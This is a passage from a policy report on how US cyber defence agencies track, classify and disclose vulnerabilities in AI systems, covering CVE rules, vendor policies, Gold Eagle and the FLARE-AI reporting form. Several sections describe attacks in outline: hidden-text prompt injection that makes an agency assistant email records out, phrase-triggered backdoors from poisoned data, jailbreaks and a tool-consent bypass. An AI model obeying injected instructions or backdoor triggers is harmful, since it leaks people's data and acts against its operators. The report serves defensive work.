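# Managing vulnerabilities and compromises of AI systems in US cyber defence agencies

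## The 2025 order and the federal vulnerability system

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14306 on June 6, 2025. The order gave the Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security until November 1, 2025 to bring AI systems into the procedures their agencies already use to manage vulnerabilities and compromises in other software. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to make a system do what its owner forbids, and a compromise is a case in which an attacker has already broken a system's security.

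The duty is a single sentence, section 5(b) of Executive Order 14144, which President Joe Biden signed in his last week in office and Trump amended instead of repealing. *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) requires the officials to "incorporate management of AI software vulnerabilities and compromises" into their agencies' existing processes and arrangements for coordinating with other agencies. They must do this through means that include tracking, responding to and reporting incidents, and sharing indicators of compromise for AI systems. An indicator of compromise is a piece of evidence, such as a network address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, suggesting that an attacker has got in. Because the word "including" comes before the list of means, agencies may also use others.

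Trump's order relies on "existing" procedures and creates neither an AI incident office nor a separate list of AI flaws. Like Biden, Trump assumed that procedures built for conventional software could be extended to cover AI. This is a reasonable first approach, because those procedures already have staff and legal authority, and AI systems run on ordinary computers. But section 5(b) does not define an AI software vulnerability or require officials to publish what they changed, so outsiders have little basis for judging compliance.

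### What changed between January and June

Biden's version was section 6(e) of the order reproduced in the White House's *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025), a message to Congress of January 16, 2025. The core of the duty is word for word the same. Biden had allowed 150 days, which set a deadline of June 15. Trump signed his order nine days before that date and moved the deadline back by four and a half months.

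Biden had required coordination only with the Director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets civilian agencies' security policy and budgets. Trump also added the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. *Rapid Reaction* (Leiserson, 2025), a section-by-section comparison of the two orders, took this to mean that the added offices would review how agencies handle AI vulnerabilities, but the order uses the weaker term "coordination".

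Trump made bigger cuts to the text around the duty. He removed a pilot project on AI defences for the energy sector, a Defense Department program to use advanced models in cyber defence, and a list of research priorities for four science agencies. Two of those priorities bear directly on section 5(b): methods for designing secure AI systems, and methods for preventing, responding to and recovering from cyber incidents that involve AI. The agencies may still fund such research, but the order no longer requires them to prioritise it. This loss matters more for language models than it would for web servers, because responders have very little practice with compromised models and decades of practice with servers.

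Official summaries of the change are unreliable. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) described AI security work as refocused on managing vulnerabilities "rather than censorship", but Biden's AI section had no provision on censorship and already included the duty to manage vulnerabilities. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, wrote in *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) that the order limits agencies' AI work to improving the automation of cybersecurity, which omits section 5(b).

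### How the government handles an ordinary flaw

The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* (2020) defines information security as protecting confidentiality (only authorised people see the information), integrity (nobody improperly changes or destroys it) and availability (authorised people can reach it when they need it). It defines an incident as an event that actually or imminently jeopardises one of these without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate a law, a security policy or the rules of acceptable use. The term therefore covers more than compromises. An employee who pastes restricted records into a public chatbot has probably caused an incident even though no attacker was involved.

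Suppose a researcher finds a bug in a widely used file-transfer program that makes it run any commands contained in a malformed request. She reports it privately to the company that makes the program. The company, or another authorised organisation, gives the bug an identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that nearly everyone in the field relies on, though it has had difficulties. The entry states which versions of the program have the bug. The company, the makers of scanning tools and every affected agency can then use the same name for it.

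Analysts then give the vulnerability a severity score, usually from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether an attacker can exploit it over the network, whether the attack needs a valid account, and how badly it would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. A bug that lets any stranger run commands scores near the top. The score measures how much harm an attack could do, not whether anyone is attacking.

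Agencies look to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog for that evidence. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that defends civilian federal networks, adds a flaw to the catalog once it has evidence of real attacks. Civilian agencies must then fix the flaw by a deadline under a binding operational directive, a compulsory order from CISA. In June 2026, CISA replaced its earlier rules with a directive that requires fast repair of high-risk flaws and lets agencies put off lower-risk ones (CISA, 2026).

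The repair is usually a patch. The vendor corrects the faulty code and releases an update, an administrator installs it, and a scanner checks the version number to confirm the installation. The patch fixes the vulnerability but does not remove an attacker who has already used it to get in, so investigators also examine the machines that were exposed. They might find a malicious file and the address it contacted, which they share with other agencies as indicators. Those agencies search their own records for the file and address, and investigate any match as a separate incident.

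This chain works because, in conventional software, every copy of a given version has the same bug, the version number shows who is exposed, a patch removes the bug for good, and attackers tend to leave the same traces in more than one place. None of these conditions is guaranteed for an AI model.

### Which agency does what

CISA does most of the work on the civilian side. The U.S. Code empowers the Secretary of Homeland Security, who acts through CISA, to issue binding operational directives, to issue emergency directives when a substantial threat appears, and to hunt for intruders inside agency networks with or without advance notice. It also requires the Secretary to run a central federal incident centre, which helps agencies detect and handle incidents, analyses what they report, and warns them of threats and vulnerabilities. CISA also leads a program that the GAO (Government Accountability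 Office, Congress's auditor) describes as supplying civilian agencies with tools for monitoring their networks. *5 Reasons Why CISA Is Indispensable to America's Cyber Defense* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that no other federal agency performs CISA's functions. If so, CISA's staffing matters a good deal to section 5(b). The Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026), in an August letter asking the GAO to look into the matter, put CISA's losses at nearly a third of its workforce.

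The Department of Defense, which the administration now also calls the Department of War, looks after its own sensitive systems. The law gives OMB's main policy-setting powers over those systems to the Secretary of Defense, and over the equivalent intelligence systems to the Director of National Intelligence. The National Security Agency (NSA) is a part of the Defense Department that spies on foreign communications and protects American ones. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* of June 2026, the NSA's director assesses the security of military, intelligence and similar systems across the government, circulates information about threats and vulnerabilities in them, and can issue emergency directives to the agencies that run them. The Director of National Intelligence can add knowledge of the attackers. A statute on GovInfo gives the Director access to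 all national intelligence that any federal agency collects, unless the President directs otherwise, so the Director could learn of an intercepted plan to tamper with a model before any defender sees a sign of it.

### The exclusion of national security systems

Section 5(b) does not apply to national security systems, because section 8(a) of the same order exempts them from sections 1 through 7, apart from one provision on encryption. (Trump's order renumbers the later sections of Biden's but still cites some of them, including 8(a), by their old numbers.) Congress defines national security systems as those used for intelligence, for code-making and code-breaking related to national security, for commanding military forces, or as part of a weapon, along with any system critical to a military or intelligence mission and any that classification rules protect at all times. Section 8(a) also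 exempts "debilitating impact systems", meaning other defence and intelligence systems that hold information whose loss or alteration would cripple the mission.

Two of the three officials named in section 5(b) run many such systems. If the exemption covers all of them, it is hard to see what role the section leaves for those two officials.

On one reading, section 5(b) makes the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence responsible for the systems that are not excluded from it. A system used for routine work such as payroll, finance, logistics or personnel management does not legally count as critical to a mission. An AI assistant that answers soldiers' questions about their pay would therefore normally fall under section 5(b), while one that helps plan air strikes would not. This leaves the Secretary of Defense with substantial work, because the department is a very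 large employer and buyer, but leaves the Director with rather little, because much of the intelligence community works on classified networks.

The other answer is that section 8(a) exempts information systems, whereas section 5(b) covers agencies' processes and their coordination with one another. On this reading, the Director of National Intelligence need not apply the order to a classified model but must still make sure that warnings about attacks on AI reach the agencies that need them. Existing law supports this reading, since it requires agencies that run national security systems to share information about incidents, threats and vulnerabilities with the federal incident centre, so far as the security rules for those systems allow. The order does not settle the question, but this seems the better reading, if only because it explains why section 5(b) names the Director.

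Section 8(b) of Biden's order gave the Secretary of Defense, acting through the NSA, 90 days to draft matching requirements for the exempt systems. The matching document, NSPM-12, came out about fourteen months after that deadline. Its section adapting Executive Order 14306 to national security systems covers cloud computing and secure voice and video calls, but does not mention flaws in AI. Elsewhere, the memorandum calls for new incident reporting standards, which could cover AI incidents along with all others.

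Rules on AI for these systems have come from other laws and memoranda. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) contains the provision of the December 2025 defence act that gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to put a department-wide AI security policy into effect. The policy must cover the models used in national defence. A week before NSPM-12, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires defence and intelligence leaders to write a joint strategy by early October 2026 that sets baseline AI security practices. A civilian benefits office and a military command can therefore be under different instructions for the same flaw in a commercial model they both use.

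### The parts of an AI system and the flaws in them

An assistant in that benefits office might read incoming letters, look up case records and draft replies. Its model learned from training data, a large body of text and examples. Training adjusted the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Serving software loads the weights, accepts requests and returns answers. The prompt is all the input the model receives for a request, here the office's standing instructions, a clerk's question and the text of the letter. The assistant is also connected to tools, in this case the records database and an email account. Because it can act through these tools, it is an agent.

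Many of the assistant's possible faults are ordinary. The serving software might fail to check passwords, letting a stranger read other people's cases. The database account might have access to every record in the department when the assistant needs only one office's. The weights might arrive in a file format that can also carry program code, so opening a malicious file would run the attacker's commands. These are AI software flaws, meaning coding or configuration errors in the programs that build, serve or connect a model. Someone can find and correct the faulty line or setting, and the process from CVE entry to patch works much as it does for the file-transfer program.

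Now suppose a claimant's letter contains a sentence in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to email ten other people's files to an outside address. The clerk cannot see the sentence, but the model processes it and follows the instruction. This is prompt injection, the placing of text in a model's input so that it follows an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The attack requires no identifiable programming mistake. It works because the model learned to follow instructions written in ordinary language and cannot reliably distinguish the office's instructions from the claimant's. Vulnerability to prompt injection is therefore a model-level flaw, a weakness in learned behaviour. The office can make the attack succeed less often by retraining the model or filtering its inputs. It can also limit the damage by removing the assistant's access to email, but this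 does not fix the weakness.

An attacker can plant a model-level flaw by tampering with the training data. Such data poisoning may create a backdoor, where the assistant behaves normally until a chosen phrase appears in a letter, and then approves the claim. The cause is somewhere in the weights, but engineers cannot read weights line by line as they read code.

It is debatable whether section 5(b) covers model-level flaws. The phrase "AI software vulnerabilities" suggests coding errors, but the same sentence calls for indicators of compromise for "AI systems", which the order defines broadly as any data system, software, hardware, application, tool or utility that operates even partly using AI. The order defines a patch as a component that modifies another component's files or settings without changing its version number, which better fits the narrower reading that the section covers only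 coding errors. A retrained model is usually released as a new version, so it would not count as a patch, though neither would many ordinary software updates.

Congress drew no such line in the defence act. Its list of threats includes "model serialization attacks" (the booby-trapped weight files), as well as prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to bypass its restrictions. It also includes model extraction, or copying a model by querying it many times, and supply chain attacks, which might arrive in a malicious code library or a poisoned dataset. The list mixes weaknesses with their results. Data leakage, for example, can result from a missing password check or from a model following an attacker's instructions. This does little harm in a policy document, which only has to make sure the department considers each item, but it is less helpful to an analyst who must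 decide whether a reported problem needs a patch, a retrained model or an investigation.

The White House broadened the scope further in NSPM-11. The memorandum's definition of AI security covers the whole "technology stack", from chips and data pipelines to finished applications. Its definition of AI incident response includes unintentional loss of performance and technical malfunctions, so it would cover a model whose performance declines without an attack.

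### Flaws in AI and flaws found by AI

Federal documents often discuss flaws in AI systems alongside flaws that AI systems find in other software, and the two are easy to confuse. Section 5 of the order, "Promoting Security with and in Artificial Intelligence", opens with AI's potential for "rapidly identifying vulnerabilities", which refers to using AI to find flaws. It addresses vulnerabilities in AI itself only in its last sentence.

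Since then, the use of AI to find vulnerabilities has drawn most of the attention. In June, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, according to the AI company Anthropic, its Claude Mythos Preview model had already found thousands of them. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), calls for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. CISA issued its new patching directive a week after the order. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA cited AI's effect on the number of flaws being found and on the time left to fix them.

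An agency could patch every bug that a model finds in its browsers and mail servers and still have no procedure for the assistant that followed instructions in the claimant's letter. The two kinds of work overlap when a model finds a coding error in the software that serves another model, and such an error can be handled through CVE as usual. They also compete for staff. Every flaw that AI finds in conventional software joins the queue that section 5(b) directs agencies to use for flaws in AI, and on the civilian side CISA has to manage that queue with far fewer people than it had when Biden signed the original order.

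## Deciding what counts as an AI vulnerability and recording it

Before an agency can set a deadline or install a patch, someone has to decide whether a reported defect is a vulnerability and whose product it is in. The CVE program decides both for most software. CISA's KEV catalog and most scanning tools list flaws by CVE identifier, so an agency that learns of a flaw without one has to track it by hand.

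### The tests for a CVE identifier

More than 530 organisations can assign CVE identifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Many are suppliers that number flaws in their own products, while others are research groups, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties. These numbering authorities all work under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on August 25, 2026.

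The rules define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers "conditions or behaviors" that allow a violation of a security policy, even an unwritten one. The word "behaviors" could include flaws in the model itself.

A numbering authority should assign an identifier if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability in a product within its scope and the vulnerability is public or soon will be. It should do so whether or not a fix exists, and it must not refuse solely because the product uses AI. If it still cannot decide after an honest effort, it should lean towards assigning an identifier so that people have a common name for the problem.

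Other rules make it harder for AI flaws to receive identifiers. A behaviour that does not affect security should not count as a vulnerability. The ability to bypass an "inherently imperfect" defence usually should not count either, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or contains a specific flaw. Flaws in products that were never publicly available should not receive identifiers.

The authority whose scope best fits the flaw, usually the supplier, has the right of first refusal to assign an identifier. Other authorities should accept a supplier's decision that its product has a vulnerability, but a supplier's refusal carries less weight. If a flaw is already public and the supplier declines to number it, or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must make its own decision and can direct another authority to assign the identifier. If the flaw is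 not yet public and the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to open a dispute. This gives a researcher whose report is refused some reason to publish it.

### Four cases

Coding errors in the tools that AI agents use are the easiest to classify. CVE-2026-78379, listed in the vulnerability database GCVE, affects Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, which includes a tool that runs Python code after a human consents. In versions before 0.8.5, an attacker could write a prompt that called this tool through a second tool, used for batching calls, with a setting that turned off the consent request. The attacker's code could then run on the agent's host machine. The attack arrives as a prompt, but the flaw is in ordinary software and fits the CVE process fully. The version number shows which users are exposed, and they can remove the flaw by upgrading.

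Prompt injection in a single commercial product can also fit a CVE record. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, republishes one for a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers. The record lists three ranges of affected GitLab versions, each ending at a fixed release, and includes CISA's rating of the technical impact as "total". GitLab could presumably fix the flaw because it controls how its product builds prompts and uses the answers, even if the underlying model stayed just as easy to manipulate.

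The flaw that led the benefits office's assistant to follow the hidden instruction in a claimant's letter might get no identifier. If the office bought the assistant from a vendor, the vendor could assign the flaw an identifier, as GitLab did. If the office's own staff built the assistant around a commercial model, it was never publicly available, and the rules advise against assigning an identifier. The office could report the problem to the model's developer, but the developer might reply that the fault lies in giving the assistant an email account.

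Even when the flaw gets a CVE number, analysts may disagree about what type it is. CVE records classify flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of flaw types. The GitLab record uses the entry for failing to neutralise input that goes into a model's prompt. According to a note on that entry, reproduced by CIRCL, a different type may fit better if the root cause is a jailbreak or the use of text from an untrusted third party, such as the claimant's letter.

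A jailbreak that works on many models is harder to classify. Suppose one string of text gets ten companies' chatbots to give instructions they normally refuse to give. If the only result is that the person who typed the string sees forbidden text, nobody has gained access to anything, and it is doubtful that there is any security impact. The training and filters that the jailbreak defeats also look like the imperfect defences that the rules discount. If the authorities did accept the jailbreak, they would have to decide how many identifiers to assign. Products that share vulnerable code must share one identifier, but products should get separate ones if they don't share the code or if it is unclear whether they do. Ten separately trained models would therefore probably need ten identifiers for one string. Leaving most chatbot jailbreaks out of the CVE list seems reasonable. Leaving out jailbreaks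 of agents seems less reasonable, because they could let an outsider use the agent's accounts, and the rules give an increase in an attacker's access as an example of a security impact.

The last case is a public dataset that an attacker has poisoned. The rules allow, but do not require, authorities to treat a product as having a vulnerability if someone has modified it to become malicious. Their examples include backdoors and supply chain compromises, but the tests for a vulnerability do not mention datasets. An authority willing to interpret the rule broadly could give the dataset an identifier to warn anyone who had not yet downloaded it. The identifier would not show which existing models were trained on the poisoned examples. Cleaning the dataset does not repair those models, and each must be retrained separately. This suggests that each should have its own identifier, but a model that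 an agency trained for internal use would again get none.

### Whether models should have identifiers

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in models. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, compares a model to a database under SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a website's search box, for example, and the website passes them on unchecked. The database works as designed, so the flaw is in the website. Similarly, NVIDIA argues, an attacker can copy a model by querying it many times because the application around it allows unlimited queries or returns too much detail. Working out whether someone's record was in the training data also exploits the model's normal operation, which the application should have restricted. When a weight file runs malicious code, NVIDIA blames the file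 format or the program that loaded the file.

NVIDIA adds that nearly all models are open to these attacks, so an identifier for one model would add nothing to what defenders already know about the whole class and would not help them fix anything. NVIDIA makes an exception for a model deliberately poisoned during training, because the resulting weights are a specific object that people can track. Even then, it would often prefer other supply chain checks, such as verifying where the data came from.

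The argument about weight files is clearly right, but the comparison with SQL injection is weaker for prompt injection. A programmer can stop SQL injection by sending the user's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats the text as an instruction. Nobody has an equally reliable way to do this with a language model.

The CVE rules address a similar situation, in which a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each vulnerable implementation must get its own identifier. If there is not, one identifier must cover them all. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether there is a secure way to build on a model that follows injected instructions. There probably is for a program that only summarises letters for a clerk. The benefits assistant, however, reads strangers'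 letters and also sends email, and the only dependable protection may be to remove one of those functions. It is a matter of judgment whether that counts as a secure way to use the model or as giving up on using it.

NVIDIA also describes CVEs as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses". This is stricter than the CVE rules, under which authorities should assign identifiers to flaws whether or not a fix exists. The authorities do consider whether two flaws can be fixed independently, but mainly to decide how many identifiers to assign.

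According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), another difficulty is that models have no distinct exploited and non-exploited states. An analyst can usually send a test request to the file-transfer program and learn whether that copy has the bug. But a model might follow a hidden instruction on three attempts out of ten, so one failed attempt proves little, and a successful attack normally leaves the model's weights unchanged. Many commercial models also run only on their developers' servers. The developer can change the model without giving users a visible version number, and the finder may then be unable to reproduce the flaw. These difficulties make it harder to write an accurate entry, but the flaw should still have one because defenders need a way to refer to it.

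According to notes published by the CVE Program (2026), Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security argued at a July 2026 forum that the program exists to solve a naming problem, and that growth in its list does not by itself mean more danger. *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, also calls for building new AI vulnerability standards into existing, trusted frameworks such as CVE.

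So far the program has leaned towards NVIDIA's position. Minutes of an October 2025 meeting of the CVE Board, which approves the rules, describe a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products should get identifiers (CVE Board, 2025). The working group that wrote it emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The tests in the August 2026 rules have no special criteria for AI.

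A workable compromise would be to assign an identifying number to a flaw in a particular released model when the finder can name the version and show a security impact in a stated setup. A backdoored weight file would qualify, and an agent model that reliably obeys one kind of hidden instruction might too. General techniques that work on almost every model would go in a catalogue of attack methods.

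### What AI vendors accept

Suppliers' own policies matter because suppliers have first refusal. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. The companies came from nine product categories kept by the market research firm Gartner. The researchers looked for a way to report vulnerabilities to each company by checking bug bounty platforms, company websites, search results and the standard file in which websites publish security contacts.

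No reporting channel could be found at 96 of the 264 companies, or 36%. Some of the other 168 offered only an email address. About 40% of all the companies paid rewards for valid reports, and another 16% had a policy but paid nothing. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Companies that supply models did better than the rest. About half of them mentioned AI, and only 8% lacked any channel.

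Piao and colleagues report that when a policy mentioned prompt injection, the attack was in scope 71% of the time. The figure was 80% for adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model misclassify them) and 90% for model extraction. These are percentages of mentions, not of companies.

| Type of flaw | Mentions in scope | Mentions out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
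| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 80% for adversarial examples therefore rests on five mentions. At most ten of the 264 companies, or under 4%, expressly invited reports of prompt injection. That figure probably understates how many would accept such reports, because a company can treat prompt injection as an ordinary security flaw under a policy that never mentions AI. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code, even though its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities. Only seven companies with a reporting channel explicitly refused reports of AI vulnerabilities.

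The numbers in the table are small, but companies were most willing to accept flaws described by their result, such as a stranger reading another customer's data. Piao and colleagues connect this with the view that a leak should be treated the same way whether a SQL injection or a prompt injection caused it. Companies were least willing to accept jailbreaks and false statements. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely, and OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly. A federal analyst who reports a model-level flaw is therefore more likely to get it accepted by showing that it can be used to steal records than by calling it a jailbreak.

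### Coordinated disclosure and VINCE

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the supplier about a flaw privately, the supplier has time to prepare a fix, and both publish on an agreed date. The CVE program does not require any particular disclosure policy. If a flaw affects several suppliers, or one of them does not respond, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Finders, suppliers and coordinators can work on a case together on its platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* describes VINCE as a joint project between the government and the institute, which is more accurate than the common description of it as a CISA platform.

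VINCE suits AI flaws in one respect, because it can bring several suppliers into one case. An AI product often depends on one company's model, running on a second company's servers, inside a third company's application. Piao and colleagues point out that a researcher may not know which model an application uses. They recommend that application vendors either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or disclose which AI services they depend on. Similarly, under the CVE rules, a supplier that is a numbering authority must notify another authority if it learns of a flaw in a component it gets from that authority, and must give it the first chance to assign an identifier.

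Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. They also found that AI researchers knew less about coordinators such as CERT and CISA than software security specialists did. Someone who discovers a jailbreak that works on ten models may send it to only one developer, or post it on social media, without considering VINCE.

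The agreed publication date gives a supplier time to finish a patch, but for many model-level flaws the supplier can only make the attack succeed less often. The finder must then either stay silent indefinitely or publish an attack that still works some of the time. A coordinator can reduce the harm by persuading suppliers to add filters before publication and by leaving the exact prompt out of the public notice, but neither step fixes the flaw.

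Authorities of last resort assign identifiers to vulnerabilities when nobody else will. Daniel Larson of CISA told the July forum that these authorities increasingly have to make decisions with incomplete technical information. Suppliers who could confirm the findings are overloaded, and AI tools are finding flaws in abandoned projects. These problems also affect AI systems, because the software that runs them often relies on small open-source components.

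### Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, called for a clearinghouse to manage the many software flaws that AI was finding. The Treasury Department was to lead its creation by July 2, working with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The White House announced it on July 14 as Gold Eagle. According to the law firm Steptoe, the order gives the clearinghouse three jobs: coordinating groups that scan the same software for flaws, finding and confirming flaws, and setting priorities for repairing them and distributing patches.

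According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, CISA worked with the Treasury to release Gold Eagle, which is meant to process vulnerability reports at scale and help defenders sort and prioritise flaws faster. Inside Privacy describes it as a way to share "AI-derived" vulnerability information among government agencies, critical infrastructure companies and open-source partners. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Gold Eagle was believed to rely on VINCE to receive reports.

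Gold Eagle therefore mainly handles flaws found by AI. It could help an agency with a coding error in the software that serves a model, but it would help much less if the agency's AI assistant follows hidden instructions, because there may be no patch to distribute.

The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* placed Gold Eagle in the Treasury and described it as already operating. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that, at launch, the administration had not specified who would oversee daily operations, how Gold Eagle would protect sensitive data or how it would work with CISA's existing programs. It added that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix flaws. By September, the law firm alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*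 (2026) listed the Treasury first among Gold Eagle's managers.

Critics doubted that better coordination would lead to more repairs. Before the launch, an opinion piece in CyberScoop warned that the clearinghouse might work like a committee, gathering information and holding meetings but stalling on the harder work. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* objected that the government and most private organisations still lack basic processes for handling vulnerabilities. If so, faster reporting will mostly add to the backlog. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. It also warned that a central store of sensitive model details and threat data could attract attackers.

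Supporters of the clearinghouse make more modest claims than the White House did. Claroty, a company that sells security for industrial equipment, expects fewer duplicate reports and less noise, and notes that some security researchers have wanted a central clearinghouse since the early 2000s. The experts interviewed for Geller (2026), *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government's promises were overblown but that the clearinghouse could be of some use in helping organisations decide what to patch first. That depends on companies choosing to share what they find, because the order cannot make them.

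### What a conventional record leaves out

A CVE record must name at least one product that is or might be affected, and must give the type or cause of the flaw if the authority can determine it. It should also include enough detail to distinguish the flaw from similar ones and list the versions that fix it. For CVE-2026-78379, this is nearly all an administrator needs, because the remedy is to upgrade any version of Amazon's tools earlier than 0.8.5.

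If the benefits office bought its assistant from a vendor, the vendor's published record of the hidden-instruction attack would have to give the assistant's version number, but not the version of the model inside it. The vendor might switch to a newer model without changing the assistant's version number, and the attack might then work more often or stop working. The rules also allow records to identify products by date, which helps with models that change on a developer's servers, but only if the developer discloses when it changed them.

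Whether a model is vulnerable also depends on its settings. An attack may fail under one set of standing instructions and work under another, or the model may be dangerous only when it has access to email. A conventional record can describe such conditions in its free text, but a scanner cannot easily search for them there. The required fields also do not include a success rate, so an attack that works 2% of the time looks the same as one that works 90% of the time. Deciding how to measure that rate is a job for the people who test fixes, but readers of the record cannot judge the danger without it.

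The list of affected copies is probably the hardest part to supply. Anyone can download a model with public weights, train it further and release it under a new name, and the copy may inherit the original's backdoor. A record for the original would not necessarily mention any of these copies. Software has a similar problem with shared components, and participants in the July forum complained that incomplete product names already make it hard to link flaws to affected products. The problem is worse with models because further training may have weakened the backdoor in some copies and left it intact in others.

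Even counting the AI entries already in the CVE list is difficult. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) uses a system of AI agents to sort entries from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain, and adversarial attacks on AI. Longpre and colleagues put the total number of CVEs related to machine learning at two, which could be right only under a very narrow definition that excludes products such as GitLab.

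Two federal decisions affect how useful these entries are. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and standard product names to CVE entries, a process known as enrichment. In 2026 NIST cut back on enrichment. The quality of an AI entry that NIST does not enrich depends on what its numbering authority wrote, and authorities have little experience of describing models. CISA plans to improve the quality of CVE data. Higher standards would help with AI flaws if they covered model versions and settings, but stricter enforcement of the existing fields alone would make little difference.

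The volume of reports leaves authorities little time for unusual cases. GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 identifiers in 2026 by August, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and participants in the July forum described duplicates, false positives and flaws that AI tools had made up. Under the CVE Program's six-month *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, leading AI companies can assign identifiers to flaws that their models discover. They must provide reproducible evidence, have humans check the findings and give usable information about affected versions. These are sensible safeguards against bad reports, but a prompt injection that works one time in five would meet the requirement for reproducible evidence only if authorities accepted a series of trials as proof.

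### FLARE-AI and the AI Vulnerability Database

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form, to collect more of the missing details. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including CISA, CERT and several AI developers. The developers said they needed to know the model, its version, how the user had accessed it and where the user was. Most existing forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to free text.

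The first questions on the form are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the report. The answers to the other two questions determine which questions follow. The reporter can then download the report or send it to several chosen developers, coordinators and databases at the same time. Optional fields cover the steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical measures such as a success rate, and an identifier for the session in which the flaw appeared, which lets the developer find that session in its own logs.

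The AI Vulnerability Database is an existing public collection of failures in AI systems, which anyone can add to. It sorts them into security, ethics and performance, so a biased hiring model can appear beside a model that leaks data. That breadth is useful to researchers, but a federal security team would have to filter out many entries that it cannot act on. Longpre and colleagues compared its form with their own and with the one that the CERT Coordination Center uses:

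| | CERT Coordination Center | AI Vulnerability Database | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities and hazards | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents |
| Required fields | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| Total fields | 23–29 | 13–19 | 17–30 |
| Kinds of information covered | 13 | 11 | 22 |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shares reports with other organisations | Yes | No | Yes |

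FLARE-AI does well in the comparison, but its designers chose the categories. Having more fields also does not guarantee a better record, because most are optional and a hurried reporter may fill in only six.

Structured fields can still omit details, as they do in the sample report that Longpre and colleagues published. The report describes an attack that recovered part of the weights of OpenAI's models through ordinary queries. Its structured field for the affected system lists only GPT-3.5-Turbo, a name OpenAI used for several successive versions. The free-text description says the attacker extracted complete matrices from two other models, ada and babbage. A program searching the structured fields for either model would miss the report.

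FLARE-AI can convert its reports into formats for CVE, CERT, CISA and the AI Vulnerability Database. Its designers disagree with NVIDIA in treating prompt injection, model extraction and data poisoning as suitable for CVE. Converting the reports cannot settle that disagreement, because a numbering authority still has to apply the CVE rules to each report it receives. Longpre and colleagues have not yet tested whether the FLARE-AI form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

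The most practical arrangement for a federal agency is probably to keep the CVE identifier where one exists and attach the extra details from a form like FLARE-AI. If a flaw has no CVE identifier, an entry in the AI Vulnerability Database would at least give agencies a public description to refer to, although it would not by itself oblige them to act.

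## Setting the deadline for fixing AI software

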